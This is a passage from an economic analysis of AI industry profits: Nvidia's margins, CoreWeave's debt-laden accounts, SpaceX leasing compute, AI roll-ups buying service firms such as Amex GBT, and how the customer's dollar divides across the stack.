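Speed alone can't explain Nvidia's 75% gross margin. In SemiAnalysis' tests, Google's Ironwood chip was slightly faster than Nvidia's B200 and cost an outside buyer about a third less per token. Nvidia's chips are fast, and they came first in every test of MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark, according to the press release reproduced in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). But companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter.

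Part of the explanation is CUDA, the software platform that Nvidia introduced in 2006 for programming its chips. Nvidia gives CUDA away, but programs written for it don't run on other companies' chips without conversion. Engineers have spent almost two decades writing CUDA code and learning how to make it fast.

Suppose a rival's chip costs 50 cents an hour less than Nvidia's, or about $4,400 less over a year of constant use. A company with 1,000 chips would save $4.4 million a year by switching. If it needed 20 engineers for a year to convert and test its software, at $500,000 each, it would take more than two years to recover the $10 million, and by then both chips would be old. A company with 100,000 chips would save $438 million a year and could easily afford the engineers. CUDA therefore discourages small customers from switching much more than large ones, which is consistent with Anthropic's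 orders for hundreds of thousands of TPUs. Coding agents may make it easier for all customers to switch by making the conversion cheaper.

Nvidia also sells the equipment that connects its chips. A large model runs on many chips at once, and they sit idle while waiting for data from one another. If better networking reduces the waiting from 30% of the time to 10%, the same chips do 29% more work, so even an expensive network can be worth buying.

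Much of Nvidia's networking business came from its 2020 purchase of Mellanox for about $7 billion. In the third quarter of fiscal 2026, Nvidia sold $8.2 billion of networking equipment. Some of that equipment is Nvidia's own design, and revenue isn't profit, but probably few purchases of a neighbouring layer of the stack have paid off so well. Nvidia bought Mellanox before the AI boom, when the price didn't yet reflect what the networks would be worth.

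Nvidia has also reserved much of its suppliers' output. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the latest quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's direct costs were about $29 billion that quarter, so the commitments would cover more than three years of production at the current rate. A rival with an equally good chip would still have to find factories to make it. If demand drops, however, Nvidia would be committed to buying parts that it couldn't sell.

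### The layers Nvidia leaves to others

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce them. TSMC is also very profitable, with operating profit of about half its revenue in 2025, so Nvidia could in principle have wanted to do the manufacturing itself.

But TSMC spends heavily to earn its profit, about $40 billion on plants and equipment in 2025, and spreads the cost over many customers, including Apple and Nvidia's competitors. If Nvidia owned the factory, those competitors would be reluctant to send their designs there. A factory that made only Nvidia's chips would lose some of TSMC's economies of scale and tie Nvidia to one manufacturing process even if another company developed a better one. Intel, which designs processors and makes most of them itself, reported an operating loss of about $13 billion in its manufacturing division in 2024.

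Nvidia and TSMC depend on each other. Nvidia has no equally good alternative manufacturer, and TSMC builds plants that would stand partly empty without Nvidia's orders. This probably reduces the risk of hold-up, in which TSMC would exploit Nvidia's dependence to demand better terms. Long commitments have given Nvidia enough supply to double its sales in a year without buying a factory. Contracts seem to work well here because the two companies can specify most of what matters, such as the quantity, the process and the delivery date.

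When a supplier's product becomes scarce, its customers' profits can fall. Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributes an expected fall in Nvidia's gross margin mainly to sharply higher memory prices. For the quarter to January, Nvidia forecasts a gross margin of 71–72% on $130 billion of revenue. At the latest quarter's margin, the same revenue would produce about $4.3 billion more gross profit. Owning a memory maker would have protected Nvidia, but it would have had to buy one before prices rose, and memory has usually been a much less profitable business than designing GPUs.

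At the other end of the stack, Nvidia publishes open-weight models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share such models. Nvidia has a good reason to support these models even if it earns nothing from them directly, because cheap models leave customers more of their budgets to spend on computing. Nvidia also benefits more from having many competing model makers than a few that are big enough to design their own chips.

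Nvidia is strong evidence that a company can profit from AI without owning a model or an application. But it is a poor counterexample to integration in general, because it owns chips, networks and software, which have to work closely together. It buys what it can specify in a contract, which fits fairly well with Teece's advice to own only the complements that are critical and hard to obtain.

### CoreWeave's other 62%

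In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave reported an adjusted EBITDA margin of 62%, close to Nvidia's operating margin of 67%. Both companies supply computing to AI developers, but these two margins are not directly comparable. EBITDA leaves out depreciation, which is how CoreWeave accounts for its main cost, the chips.

CoreWeave made a net loss of $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, after recording $1.89 billion of depreciation and amortisation and $846 million of interest. For each $100 of revenue, it recorded about $52 of depreciation and amortisation and $23 of interest, and lost about $19.

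| | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | $62 |
| Depreciation and amortisation | −$52 |
| Other costs that the adjusted figure leaves out | −$4 |
| Operating profit | $6 |
| Interest | −$23 |
| Tax and other items | −$2 |
| Net loss | −$19 |

If CoreWeave had rented the same equipment for $52 instead of buying it, its adjusted EBITDA margin would have been 10%.

Depreciation reflects a real cost for CoreWeave, which bought its chips, usually with borrowed money, and will have to replace them when they wear out or go out of date. Some investors prefer EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, because depreciation isn't a cash payment in the quarter when CoreWeave records it.

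Operating profit also depends on an estimate of how long the chips will last. CoreWeave spreads the cost of its servers over six years. If they were worth using for only four, and all of its depreciation were on servers, depreciation would rise by half, from $1.89 billion to about $2.8 billion a quarter, and the operating margin would fall from 6% to about −20%. The actual effect would be smaller, because some of the depreciation is on longer-lived assets such as electrical systems.

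CoreWeave's interest expense was almost four times its operating profit. At an assumed interest rate of 9%, that expense implies about $38 billion of debt. Annualized operating profit of roughly $0.9 billion would be a return of a little over 2% on that debt, without counting shareholders' money.

CoreWeave's fast growth makes its results look worse, because it has to pay for buildings, staff and power before a new data centre is full. In its second-quarter results release, CoreWeave (2026), chief executive Michael Intrator said that scale was beginning to turn into "expanding operating leverage", meaning that revenue was growing faster than costs. There is a little evidence for this, since the operating margin was about 4% a year earlier. But interest costs have grown too. AP's *CoreWeave* (2025) gives revenue of $1.36 billion and a net loss of $110 million for the third quarter of 2025,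 so revenue has since grown 2.7 times and the loss more than six times.

Much of the money that AI developers pay CoreWeave ends up with Nvidia. CoreWeave has $52 of depreciation for each $100 it bills. If two thirds of that is for Nvidia's equipment, then at Nvidia's gross margin about $26 of the $100 is gross profit for Nvidia, compared with $6 of operating profit for CoreWeave. The two thirds is an assumption, but CoreWeave would make far less than Nvidia with any plausible figure.

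Nvidia has nevertheless helped CoreWeave grow. It owns shares in the company, and in 2025 it agreed to buy computing capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell, under a contract initially worth $6.3 billion. This support gives Nvidia another large customer that isn't designing a competing chip, and it gives lenders some assurance that CoreWeave can repay its debts. CoreWeave's added value, in Brandenburger and Stuart's sense, is limited because other companies can buy the same chips and rent them out. Beyond the chips, CoreWeave offers the skill to install them quickly and keep them running, and a willingness to borrow.

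### CoreWeave's attempts to integrate

CoreWeave has tried to become harder to replace by buying software companies. In 2025 it paid a reported $1.7 billion for Weights & Biases, whose tools developers use to track model training. It then made three smaller purchases: OpenPipe, which helps companies train agents by reinforcement learning; Marimo, which makes a programming notebook; and Monolith, which applies AI to engineering problems.

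A customer that manages its training with CoreWeave's tools might be slower to move to another cloud, much as CUDA keeps developers on Nvidia's chips. Unlike CUDA, though, Weights & Biases won its customers by working with any cloud. If CoreWeave made it work best on its own machines, customers who use Amazon or Google could leave. But the software does little to keep customers on CoreWeave's cloud if it works equally well on the others. Cursor faced a similar choice after SpaceX bought it.

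CoreWeave doesn't report separate profits for these businesses, so outsiders can't calculate how much the businesses have earned. They may have brought in customers, but they can't yet have changed the company's economics much, because a high-margin software business with substantial sales would have raised the operating margin by more than two percentage points in a year.

CoreWeave also tried to integrate in the other direction. In July 2025 it agreed to buy Core Scientific, which owns data centres that CoreWeave rents, for about $9 billion in shares. CoreWeave said the purchase would eliminate more than $10 billion of future lease payments. The net saving would have been less than $10 billion, because CoreWeave would have taken on the cost of owning the buildings and given up shares to pay for them. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer in October 2025, and many of them evidently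 thought the company would be worth more on its own.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX owns data centres, the Grok models and, since August, Cursor, so it is more integrated than Nvidia or CoreWeave. It also rents computing to competitors. Anthropic and Google have agreed to pay it about $2.15 billion a month in total, including $1.25 billion from Anthropic.

Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues that these rentals show SpaceX's valuable AI asset is its servers rather than Grok. If Grok gave SpaceX a lasting advantage, it would be odd to rent the servers to Anthropic, a rival. The capacity was idle, so SpaceX earned more by renting it out than it could by using it for its own models.

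SpaceX's AI division, which it now calls Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026) reports that $538 million came from advertising on X and $7.02 billion from "solutions and infrastructure". That category combines leasing with Grok subscriptions and Cursor, and SpaceX didn't report leasing revenue separately.

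Second-quarter results suggest that leasing provided roughly three quarters of the division's revenue in the third quarter. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that newly signed cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the second quarter's $2.56 billion of AI revenue, which leaves about $0.96 billion from other sources. If those sources brought in the same amount in the third quarter and Cursor added its $608 million, leasing brought in about $6.0 billion. If they instead grew by half, leasing brought in about $5.5 billion.

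This also means the two leases can't both have run at the full rate all quarter, because $2.15 billion a month would come to $6.45 billion. Leasing revenue may therefore rise further in the fourth quarter without new customers.

SpaceX's profit is harder to divide among its divisions. Gerut reports that SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion in the third quarter, including $2.37 billion from the division that contains Starlink, its satellite internet service. That leaves about $0.4 billion for the AI and rocket divisions together. The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030* (2026) puts the AI division's operating loss in the second quarter at $1.26 billion and Starlink's profit at $1.7 billion. Since SpaceX as a whole lost $143 million that quarter, the rocket division must have lost about $0.6 billion. If the rocket division broke even in the third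 quarter, AI earned about $0.4 billion. If it lost another $0.6 billion, AI earned about $1.0 billion.

The AI division went from losing $1.26 billion to earning between $0.4 billion and $1.0 billion in three months, while leasing revenue rose by around $4 billion. Leasing almost certainly caused most of the change. It probably earned more than the division's entire profit, while SpaceX's own products still lost money. Unless leasing itself was unprofitable in the second quarter, Grok, X and the rest of the division lost at least $1.26 billion that quarter. To break even in the third quarter, they would have had to improve their result by at least that much.

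The size of their loss depends on how SpaceX divides the cost of its data centres. When it switches a building full of chips from training Grok to serving Anthropic, the cost moves from Grok to leasing, but SpaceX spends the same total. Tunguz (2026) gives the AI division an operating margin of −199% for 2025, a loss of about $6.4 billion, but part of that loss was the cost of chips that SpaceX now leases out. Cursor may also have improved or worsened the result, but SpaceX hasn't reported Cursor's profit separately.

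The profit is small compared with what SpaceX is spending. The AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice its revenue. Spread over six years, that adds about $0.7 billion to costs in each later quarter, roughly as much as the division's third-quarter profit. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company's total capital spending will rise from $19.6 billion in the third quarter to between $35 billion and $40 billion in the fourth. SpaceX has to keep finding tenants for the new capacity or find much better uses of its own.

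### How much of the profit is scarcity?

Demand for what all three companies sell has exceeded supply. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% in the next fiscal year and called the outlook supply-constrained, so Nvidia expects to sell everything it can get its suppliers to make. High profits in such a market could come from a lasting advantage or, temporarily, from having capacity when others don't.

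Nvidia's past margins give a rough idea of how much of its current profit depends on the shortage. In the three fiscal years to January 2022, before ChatGPT, its gross margin was 62–65%. If its chips, software and networks can earn a 65% margin without a shortage, Nvidia would have to cut its prices by 28% to return to that level at today's costs. If it sold the same quantity, quarterly revenue would fall from $115.8 billion to about $83 billion and operating profit from $77.5 billion to $45 billion.

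By that measure, scarcity accounts for about two fifths of Nvidia's profit, and the rest would still be very large. The comparison is rough, since Nvidia sold mostly gaming chips in some of those years, and its data-centre systems may deserve a higher margin because they include more networking and software. On the other hand, it had fewer serious rivals in AI chips then than it has now. Sales volume might also fall when the shortage ends, if customers have been ordering early to secure supply.

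Competition has had little effect on Nvidia's gross margin so far. The margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% over a year in which Google became a large seller of TPUs. But when Nvidia can't fill all its orders, other customers buy the chips that a customer leaving for Google would have bought. Competition won't really test Nvidia's position until Nvidia has unsold chips and has to win customers back.

Nvidia's customer base gives some reason to expect it to lose pricing power then. The largest cloud companies, several of which design their own chips, bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products in the latest quarter, or 56% of the total. Sales to smaller clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, describes this breadth as a rebuttal to those who think AI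 is a bubble. Buyers outside the largest clouds are less able to design chips, but many are GPU clouds with heavy debts that could quickly stop ordering if lenders lost confidence.

CoreWeave shows that a shortage of computing doesn't make every supplier rich. It has had plenty of demand, but it bought its chips at prices that already reflected the shortage and paid interest on the money it borrowed to buy them. When rents fall, long contracts protect a GPU cloud until they expire, provided its customers can pay. After that, it has to rent out old chips in competition with newer ones, possibly while still paying off the debt. The research firm Gartner forecasts, according to EconoTimes, that more than 80% of companies like CoreWeave will lose their independence by 2030. Gartner also estimates that data-centre owners will need $8.5 trillion through 2030 and that AI-linked revenue will be at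 most $3.6 trillion.

SpaceX's leasing profit looks the most temporary of the three. Anthropic seems to have paid a premium of up to 40–50% for computing at short notice. If SpaceX's leases include a 40% premium, SpaceX would have brought in about $1.7 billion less for the same capacity at long-contract prices, and its AI division would have made a loss. The premium could be smaller, since Anthropic's lease may not count as short-term.

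SpaceX also depends on very few tenants. One buyer, which the filing calls "Customer B" and The Next Web identifies as probably Anthropic, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the second quarter. The cloud agreements that SpaceX signed that quarter guaranteed $14.1 billion of sales, equal to about 11 months of Anthropic's payments at the full rate, although Anthropic's contract nominally runs to May 2029. Anthropic may need SpaceX less once its own dedicated capacity is ready.

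SpaceX's management expects cloud services to remain the largest contributor in the near term, according to S&P Global (2026), and the company may well find other tenants while the shortage lasts. Owning Grok and Cursor gives it another use for the chips if a tenant leaves, an option CoreWeave lacks, and should strengthen its position in rent negotiations. That fallback helps only if the products can earn enough. In the third quarter, everything SpaceX's AI division sold apart from computing, including advertising on X, brought in at most about $2 billion, a little over half of Anthropic's rent for a full quarter.

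## AI companies that own the service business itself

A law firm that rents Harvey's software still does the legal work, bills the client and keeps much of the benefit from the time saved. Some AI companies want that benefit for themselves, so they sell the finished work, such as a reviewed contract or an answered support call, rather than the software. They either start a service firm or buy one. An AI roll-up is investors' term for a company that buys service firms and automates them. PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI* (2026) describes such buyers in accounting, property management and customer service.

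### Why buy the firm instead of selling it software

General Catalyst, a venture capital firm that funds roll-ups, puts the yearly revenue of American service industries at more than $6 trillion in *The Future of Services* (2025), compared with $370 billion for software. The comparison makes roll-ups look more lucrative than they are, because most of the $6 trillion goes on wages and other costs. Still, a software seller has to compete for a customer's technology budget, which is usually much smaller than the wage bill. Contrary Research's *The Vertical AI Playbook* quotes Will Quist, a partner at the investment firm Slow Ventures, as saying that selling software to many older industries is "not worth the squeeze". He would rather buy a firm, give it proprietary software and use the extra cash to buy the next one.

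Suppose a service firm has $100 of revenue and $85 of costs, including $60 for labour. AI then takes over 30% of the labour, which saves $18.

| | Before | Automated, same prices | Automated, prices 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $100 | $90 |
| Labour | $60 | $42 | $42 |
| Other costs | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Profit before AI costs | $15 | $33 | $23 |
| Profit margin | 15% | 33% | 26% |

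At unchanged prices, the firm's profit more than doubles. If competition forces it to cut prices by 10%, clients get $10 of the $18 saving. If prices fall by 18%, clients get the whole saving, and the firm is left with its original profit minus the cost of the AI.

A software company might charge this firm $5 a year for the same automation. If it owned the firm, it would get the whole $18, but it would first have to buy the firm, which costs $150 at ten times profit. It would then earn $33 a year, $28 more than it would from selling the software. That extra $28 is a 19% return on the $150. After the 10% price cut, the return is 12%, compared with the 10% the firm was already earning on its purchase price without any AI.

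The higher profit lasts only while the firm's rivals can't get similar software from another supplier. If a software company sells to every accounting firm in a city, all their costs fall, and competition will probably make them pass most of the savings to clients. A roll-up can keep its software to itself, so only its own firms' costs fall and they have little reason to cut prices.

The example also assumes that the firm reduces its wage bill. Alexander Taubman, who runs the roll-up Long Lake, says he would rather use the spare time to serve more customers (Buteau, *Lessons from Alexander Taubman*). With 30% of their work automated, the same employees could handle 43% more business. If the firm found that much business at its old prices, and its other costs grew in proportion, its profit would rise to about $47. If it found no extra business and kept all its employees, its profit would stay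 at $15. Accounting is therefore attractive to roll-ups, since accounting firms have more customers than they can serve (Orekoff, 2026, *The fastest way to bring AI to accounting*).

### What the investors report

General Catalyst has earmarked about half of a $1.5 billion fund for this kind of purchase, according to Private Equity Wire. The figures for its companies come from General Catalyst, which profits if other investors believe them. Most date from August 2025.

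| Company | What it bought | Claimed effect of AI | Claimed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | Call centres, including PartnerHero | Can fully automate over 80% of customer contacts | Gross margin of 60–65% or more |
| Dwelly | Six UK letting agencies | Repair waits 40% shorter | EBITDA margin doubled where fully deployed |
| Long Lake | 18 service businesses | 25–30% higher productivity in managing homeowners' associations | Not given |
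| Titan | RFA, an IT support firm | Could automate up to 30% of the workload | Not given |
| Eudia | Johnson Hana, a legal services company | Can automate most legal work | Not given |

None of these claims gives a margin both before and after automation. Dwelly's comes closest, but a doubled margin could mean a rise from 20% to 40% or from 3% to 6%. The claim also covers only the agencies where the technology is fully deployed, which may be the ones where it worked best.

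Crescendo makes the most specific claim, a margin of 60–65%. Capital and Clarity's newsletter article *The General Catalyst Behind $1.5 Billion of AI Roll-Ups* relays a claim that this is four times the margin of traditional operators, which would put theirs at about 15%. To get from 15% to 60% at the same prices, a call centre has to cut its direct costs from $85 to $40 for each $100 of revenue. That is conceivable if AI really handles four fifths of the calls. But General Catalyst wrote that Crescendo was still rolling out its software to PartnerHero's 200 customers, so the 60–65% may describe only the first customers to get it.

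Crescendo's strategy depends on charging for each problem it resolves. If it billed by the hour, as many call centres do, automating most of the calls would eliminate most of its revenue. Its clients can still compare its price with that of software from a company such as Decagon, which automates the same work without owning a call centre.

Titan raised $74 million and bought RFA, which provides IT support to more than 400 clients in financial services. Titan's founders came mainly from technology companies. According to CRN's *Titan Scores $74M Funding To Build AI Platform And Acquire MSPs*, they started by working with many IT support firms and building tools for them, and they hired experienced advisers from the industry. So Titan could learn how these firms work, and test its early tools, without owning one. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Titan* argues that real gains require putting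 AI at the core of a business instead of adding it to existing systems. That may be right, but the 30% figure is a projection, and the only result General Catalyst has reported for Titan is that some routine tasks, such as setting up a new user, now take minutes instead of weeks.

If each Long Lake employee gets through 25–30% more work, the labour needed for a given job falls by only 20–23%. In the example above, the saving would be $12 to $14 instead of $18.

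Capital and Clarity also reports that Long Lake raised $670 million and reached $100 million of EBITDA in under two years. This is weak evidence that its AI works, because a roll-up buys most of its early earnings. If Long Lake had spent all $670 million on firms priced at seven times EBITDA, it would have bought about $96 million of EBITDA before automating anything. Roll-ups can also profit without improving the firms, because large companies usually sell for higher multiples of their earnings than small ones. Ten small firms that each earn $1 million might cost $60 million in total, and investors might value the combined group at $100 million.

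### Long Lake buys a public company

In May 2026 Long Lake agreed to buy American Express Global Business Travel (Amex GBT), which manages business trips for other companies. Bloomberg's *General Catalyst's Long Lake to Buy Amex GBT for $6.3 Billion* (2026) reports a price of $9.50 a share, 60% above the last closing price. TourMaG's *Amex GBT rachetée par Long Lake, spécialisée dans l'IA* reports that the purchase was complete by 1 October. Because Amex GBT was a listed company, its filings make this the best-documented purchase by an AI roll-up.

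The investment bank Rothschild & Co valued Amex GBT for its board. Global Business Travel Group's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the bank's three estimates: $6.00–7.50 a share based on earlier takeovers, $6.25–9.00 based on similar listed companies, and $6.50–10.00 based on the cash that management expected the company to generate on its own. Long Lake's price was above the first two ranges and near the top of the third.

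With 534 million shares, Long Lake's premium over the last closing price comes to about $1.9 billion. To earn 12% a year on that, the middle of the range of rates Rothschild used, Long Lake needs roughly $230 million of extra profit every year. Amex GBT's adjusted earnings were about $440 million, before interest and tax but after spending on software development, so Long Lake would have to raise them by about half to justify the premium. If the stock market had undervalued the company and it was really worth $8.25 a share, the middle of Rothschild's cash-flow estimate, about $80 million a year would be enough.

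That may be possible. Quartr's *Global Business Travel Group (GBTG) Proxy filing summary* gives revenue of $840 million for the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, $230 million is about 7% of a year's revenue. If automation saved 18% of revenue, as in the earlier example, Long Lake could pass more than half of the savings to clients and still earn the $230 million. But Amex GBT's costs may be quite different from those in the example.

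The previous owners have already received their share in cash, so Long Lake carries the risk that the automation disappoints. According to Quartr's summary, Amex GBT contacted 64 possible counterparties and held several rounds of bidding, which probably helped raise the price. American Express (2026), which owned about 30% of the company, expected to receive $1.5 billion and record a pre-tax gain of $975 million.

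Automation may also take time. Taubman said Long Lake's early purchases took "over a year" to show business results, though he now sees almost immediate time savings, according to Business Travel News Europe's *Long Lake's transformation plan for Amex GBT will take years*. He also said about 80% of the company's AI infrastructure serves all the industries it works in, which should make each new purchase easier to automate. But Amex GBT is far larger than a manager of homeowners' associations. Investors had long worried about its older technology, and it was still absorbing CWT, a competitor it had bought, according to Business Travel News Europe's *AI-Driven Long Lake Agrees to Take Amex GBT Off Market*.

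Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm that advised Long Lake, announced that a Long Lake subsidiary was issuing $1 billion of notes at 7.625% to help pay for the purchase. Interest on those notes alone is $76 million a year, about a sixth of the $440 million. S&P Global reports that the rating agency Fitch put Amex GBT on watch for a possible downgrade because the deal might raise its debt relative to its earnings. Amex GBT warned shareholders that some customers could end or change their contracts when the company changed hands.

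Even if profits rise, it will be hard to tell how much of the increase came from Long Lake's ownership. In March, before the deal, Amex GBT's chief executive told investors that its AI was already bringing in revenue and lowering costs, according to Travel Weekly's *AI-focused firm is a surprise buyer for Amex GBT*. The $440 million also includes savings that management expected in 2026 from the CWT merger. A higher margin in 2027 could therefore reflect that merger, AI that Amex GBT would have adopted anyway, or Long Lake's engineers.

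### Owning a law firm

In most US states, AI companies can't buy law firms because only lawyers may own them. Investors get around this with management services organizations, which are separate companies that they own and that provide law firms with technology and office staff for a fee. The lawyers keep the firm and its clients. *The Next Roll-Up Target* (Mergers & Acquisitions, 2026) describes these organizations as a way into a $400 billion market.

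This is only partial integration. If AI saves the law firm $18 of lawyers' time and the fee is fixed, the lawyers keep the $18 until they renegotiate with the investors. The investors can raise the fee later, but the lawyers control the client relationships and can bargain for much of the gain. Illinois has moved to tighten its oversight of these arrangements. Mergers & Acquisitions' *PE's Law Firm Roll-Up Strategy Faces New Guardrails, But Not Roadblocks* (2026) reports that dealmakers expect private equity to stay interested if the deals are well structured.

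In July 2025 Eudia bought Johnson Hana, whose staff of more than 300 do legal work for companies' in-house departments. Eudia now sells their work together with its software on subscription. General Catalyst says this lets Eudia capture "the full value chain" of legal services, but gives no profit figures to support the claim.

Crosby and Norm Law have started law firms built around AI. A new firm has no purchase price to recover and no established ways of working to change, but it has to win every client itself.

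The firm's owner is also responsible for its mistakes, whereas software companies usually limit their liability by contract. Suppose a firm does jobs for $100 each and one job in 1,000 contains an error that costs it $5,000. Errors then cost an average of $5 a job. If automation raised the error rate to five in 1,000, errors would cost $25 a job, and the extra $20 would exceed the $18 saved on labour. Having lawyers check the AI's work can prevent this, but their time reduces the saving, and Tenet's frequent omissions suggest that legal work would need a lot of checking.

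### Model makers as consultants

In May 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a company that helps other businesses use AI. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) says that its venture will serve mid-sized companies, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside the venture's own. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches $4bn Deployment Company with TPG, Advent, Bain, and Brookfield* reports that OpenAI announced a similar plan.

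| | Anthropic's venture | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Main partners | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Control | Stand-alone company | OpenAI owns a majority and controls it |
| Capital | $1.5 billion, according to press reports | More than $4 billion |
| AI consultancy acquired | Fractional AI | Tomoro |

The partners are mostly private equity firms, which buy companies to improve and resell them. Anthropic also lists Apollo, General Atlantic and Sequoia among its venture's backers. JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026) reports that the three lead partners are each investing about $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, which would leave around $450 million for the others. Anthropic's venture did not disclose what it paid for Fractional AI, according to Lowenstein, the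 law firm that represented the seller.

OpenAI's reported terms are the most unusual. Quartz (2026), citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI promised its outside investors 17.5% a year for five years. On $4 billion, that is $700 million a year. If the return compounds and OpenAI pays it at the end, the investors would receive about $9 billion, including their original $4 billion. Long Lake's notes pay less than half that rate. If OpenAI has to cover any shortfall, the arrangement looks more like expensive borrowing than a partnership with shared risk.

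Quartz also reports that the deal valued the venture at $10 billion and that OpenAI was initially investing $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion. At that valuation, $500 million would buy about 5%. OpenAI's majority must therefore come mostly from things other than cash, presumably its models and engineers.

These ventures differ from roll-ups because the client still owns its business and keeps the labour savings. The model maker gains mainly by selling more tokens. Suppose Anthropic's venture charges a client $1 million for a project and makes no profit on it, but the client then spends $500,000 a year on Claude. At an 85% gross margin, Anthropic earns $425,000 a year before research costs, for as long as the client stays.

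Private equity firms that back these ventures can gain twice, because many of the likely clients are companies they own. They share in a venture's profits and also benefit when their own companies cut costs. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity* (2026) describes those companies as a ready-made sales channel, since many mid-sized ones lack the expertise to introduce AI themselves, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) calls them a captive distribution channel. But a firm that backs a venture has a reason to recommend that venture's models to its companies even if a competitor's would suit them better.

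Anthropic's venture also puts it in direct competition with the largest consulting firms (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*). Consulting depends heavily on skilled staff, which may be why both ventures started by buying consultancies.

### Competitors and the model bill

Established firms can adopt AI without selling themselves to an AI company. In October 2026 Citrin Cooperman, one of the 25 largest American accounting firms, bought the AI consultancy Rosetree Solutions. *Citrin Cooperman adds AI consulting firm* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the deal will give the firm's mid-sized clients help with AI that was mostly available only to large companies. If Citrin Cooperman also uses that expertise in its own accounting work, it could lower its costs much as a roll-up would. A roll-up competing for the same clients would then have to share more of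 its savings with them.

Roll-ups also compete with other investors to buy firms. *Accounting firm M&A on the rise* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the number of accounting mergers and acquisitions rose by 26% in 2025 and kept climbing in 2026, mostly because of private equity. More bidders usually mean higher purchase prices. If a roll-up had to pay $220 instead of $150 for the firm in the example, its return after the 10% price cut would fall from 12% to 8%.

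Many of these companies also rent the models behind their automation. *Business-travel payments provide an early test for agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Amex GBT uses Anthropic's Claude to help travellers plan and book trips within their employers' rules. Renting is less dangerous for a service firm than it was for Cursor, because the model bill is small compared with what clients pay. If the firm in the example spends $3 on models and their price doubles, its profit falls from $30 to $27. Heavier use could reduce profit more. Harvey's direct costs grew almost fivefold in five months, and the same growth would raise the $3 to about $14, leaving only $4 of the $18 saved on labour.

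## What comparisons across many firms show

Cursor's accounts alone can't separate the effect of its own models from the effect of its changing customer mix. Comparing many companies could isolate the effect of owning more of the stack, if the companies that own more were otherwise similar to the rest. Investors and suppliers produced most of the recent comparisons, and the academic studies mostly measure something other than profit.

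### Dividing the customer's dollar

In November 2026 Tunguz, a venture capitalist, divided the gross profit from an AI product among five layers. He gave applications 40%, GPU clouds 28%, inference vendors 24%, data centres 5% and power 3%. An inference vendor here is any company that runs models and sells the tokens.

Tunguz compares the layers in dollars per watt per year, the amount each charges for one watt of computing capacity over a year. CoreWeave's annualized third-quarter revenue was $14.64 billion and it had about 1.6 billion watts in use, so it charged roughly $9 a watt. Data-centre rent is about $2 of that, including 80 cents for electricity. Tunguz modelled an inference vendor that runs a large model on Nvidia's GB300 systems, pays $9 a watt and charges $15. An application that pays $15 and has a 40% gross margin must charge $25.

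| Layer | Charge per watt | Left after paying the layer below | Share of the $25 | Share after two corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | $0.80 | $0.80 | 3% | – |
| Data centre | $1.98 | $1.18 | 5% | 5% |
| Nvidia | – | – | – | 11% |
| GPU cloud | $9.00 | $7.02 | 28% | 11% |
| Inference vendor | $15.00 | $6.00 | 24% | 27% |
| Application | $25.00 | $10.00 | 40% | 46% |

The five amounts add up to the full $25 that the customer pays, so Tunguz's "gross profit" includes some large costs. The last column removes two of them, electricity and the wear and ageing of the chips. The 80 cents for electricity is the power company's revenue, not its profit. Depreciation takes about 52% of CoreWeave's revenue, or $4.65 of the $9, which leaves the GPU cloud with $2.37. Tunguz also leaves out Nvidia, which by the earlier rough estimate makes a profit of about $2.32 from that $4.65, almost as much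 as the GPU cloud. Memory makers are missing too, and Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* (2026), from another venture firm, puts SK hynix's operating margin at 76%.

Applications get the largest share in the table, 40% of the total, because Tunguz assumed that they have a 40% margin. If he had assumed 20%, they would get 20% and GPU clouds would get 37%. If he had used Cursor's margin from the previous winter, −23%, applications' share would be negative.

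The inference vendor's share is almost as uncertain. Elsewhere Tunguz quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis as saying that Anthropic's revenue has reached $50 million per megawatt, or $50 a watt. Replacing the $15 with $50 would raise the inference share from 24% to 49% and reduce the GPU clouds' share to 8%. Neither calculation subtracts the cost of training the model.

The figures for the lower layers are more reliable because they come from company filings and leases. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* gives a similar figure for CoreWeave, $10 million to $12 million of revenue per megawatt. But prices are changing quickly, and CoreWeave says new four- and five-year contracts are moving to between $20 million and $25 million per megawatt. An inference vendor that paid $20 million per megawatt, or $20 a watt, and still charged $15 a watt would lose $5 a watt.

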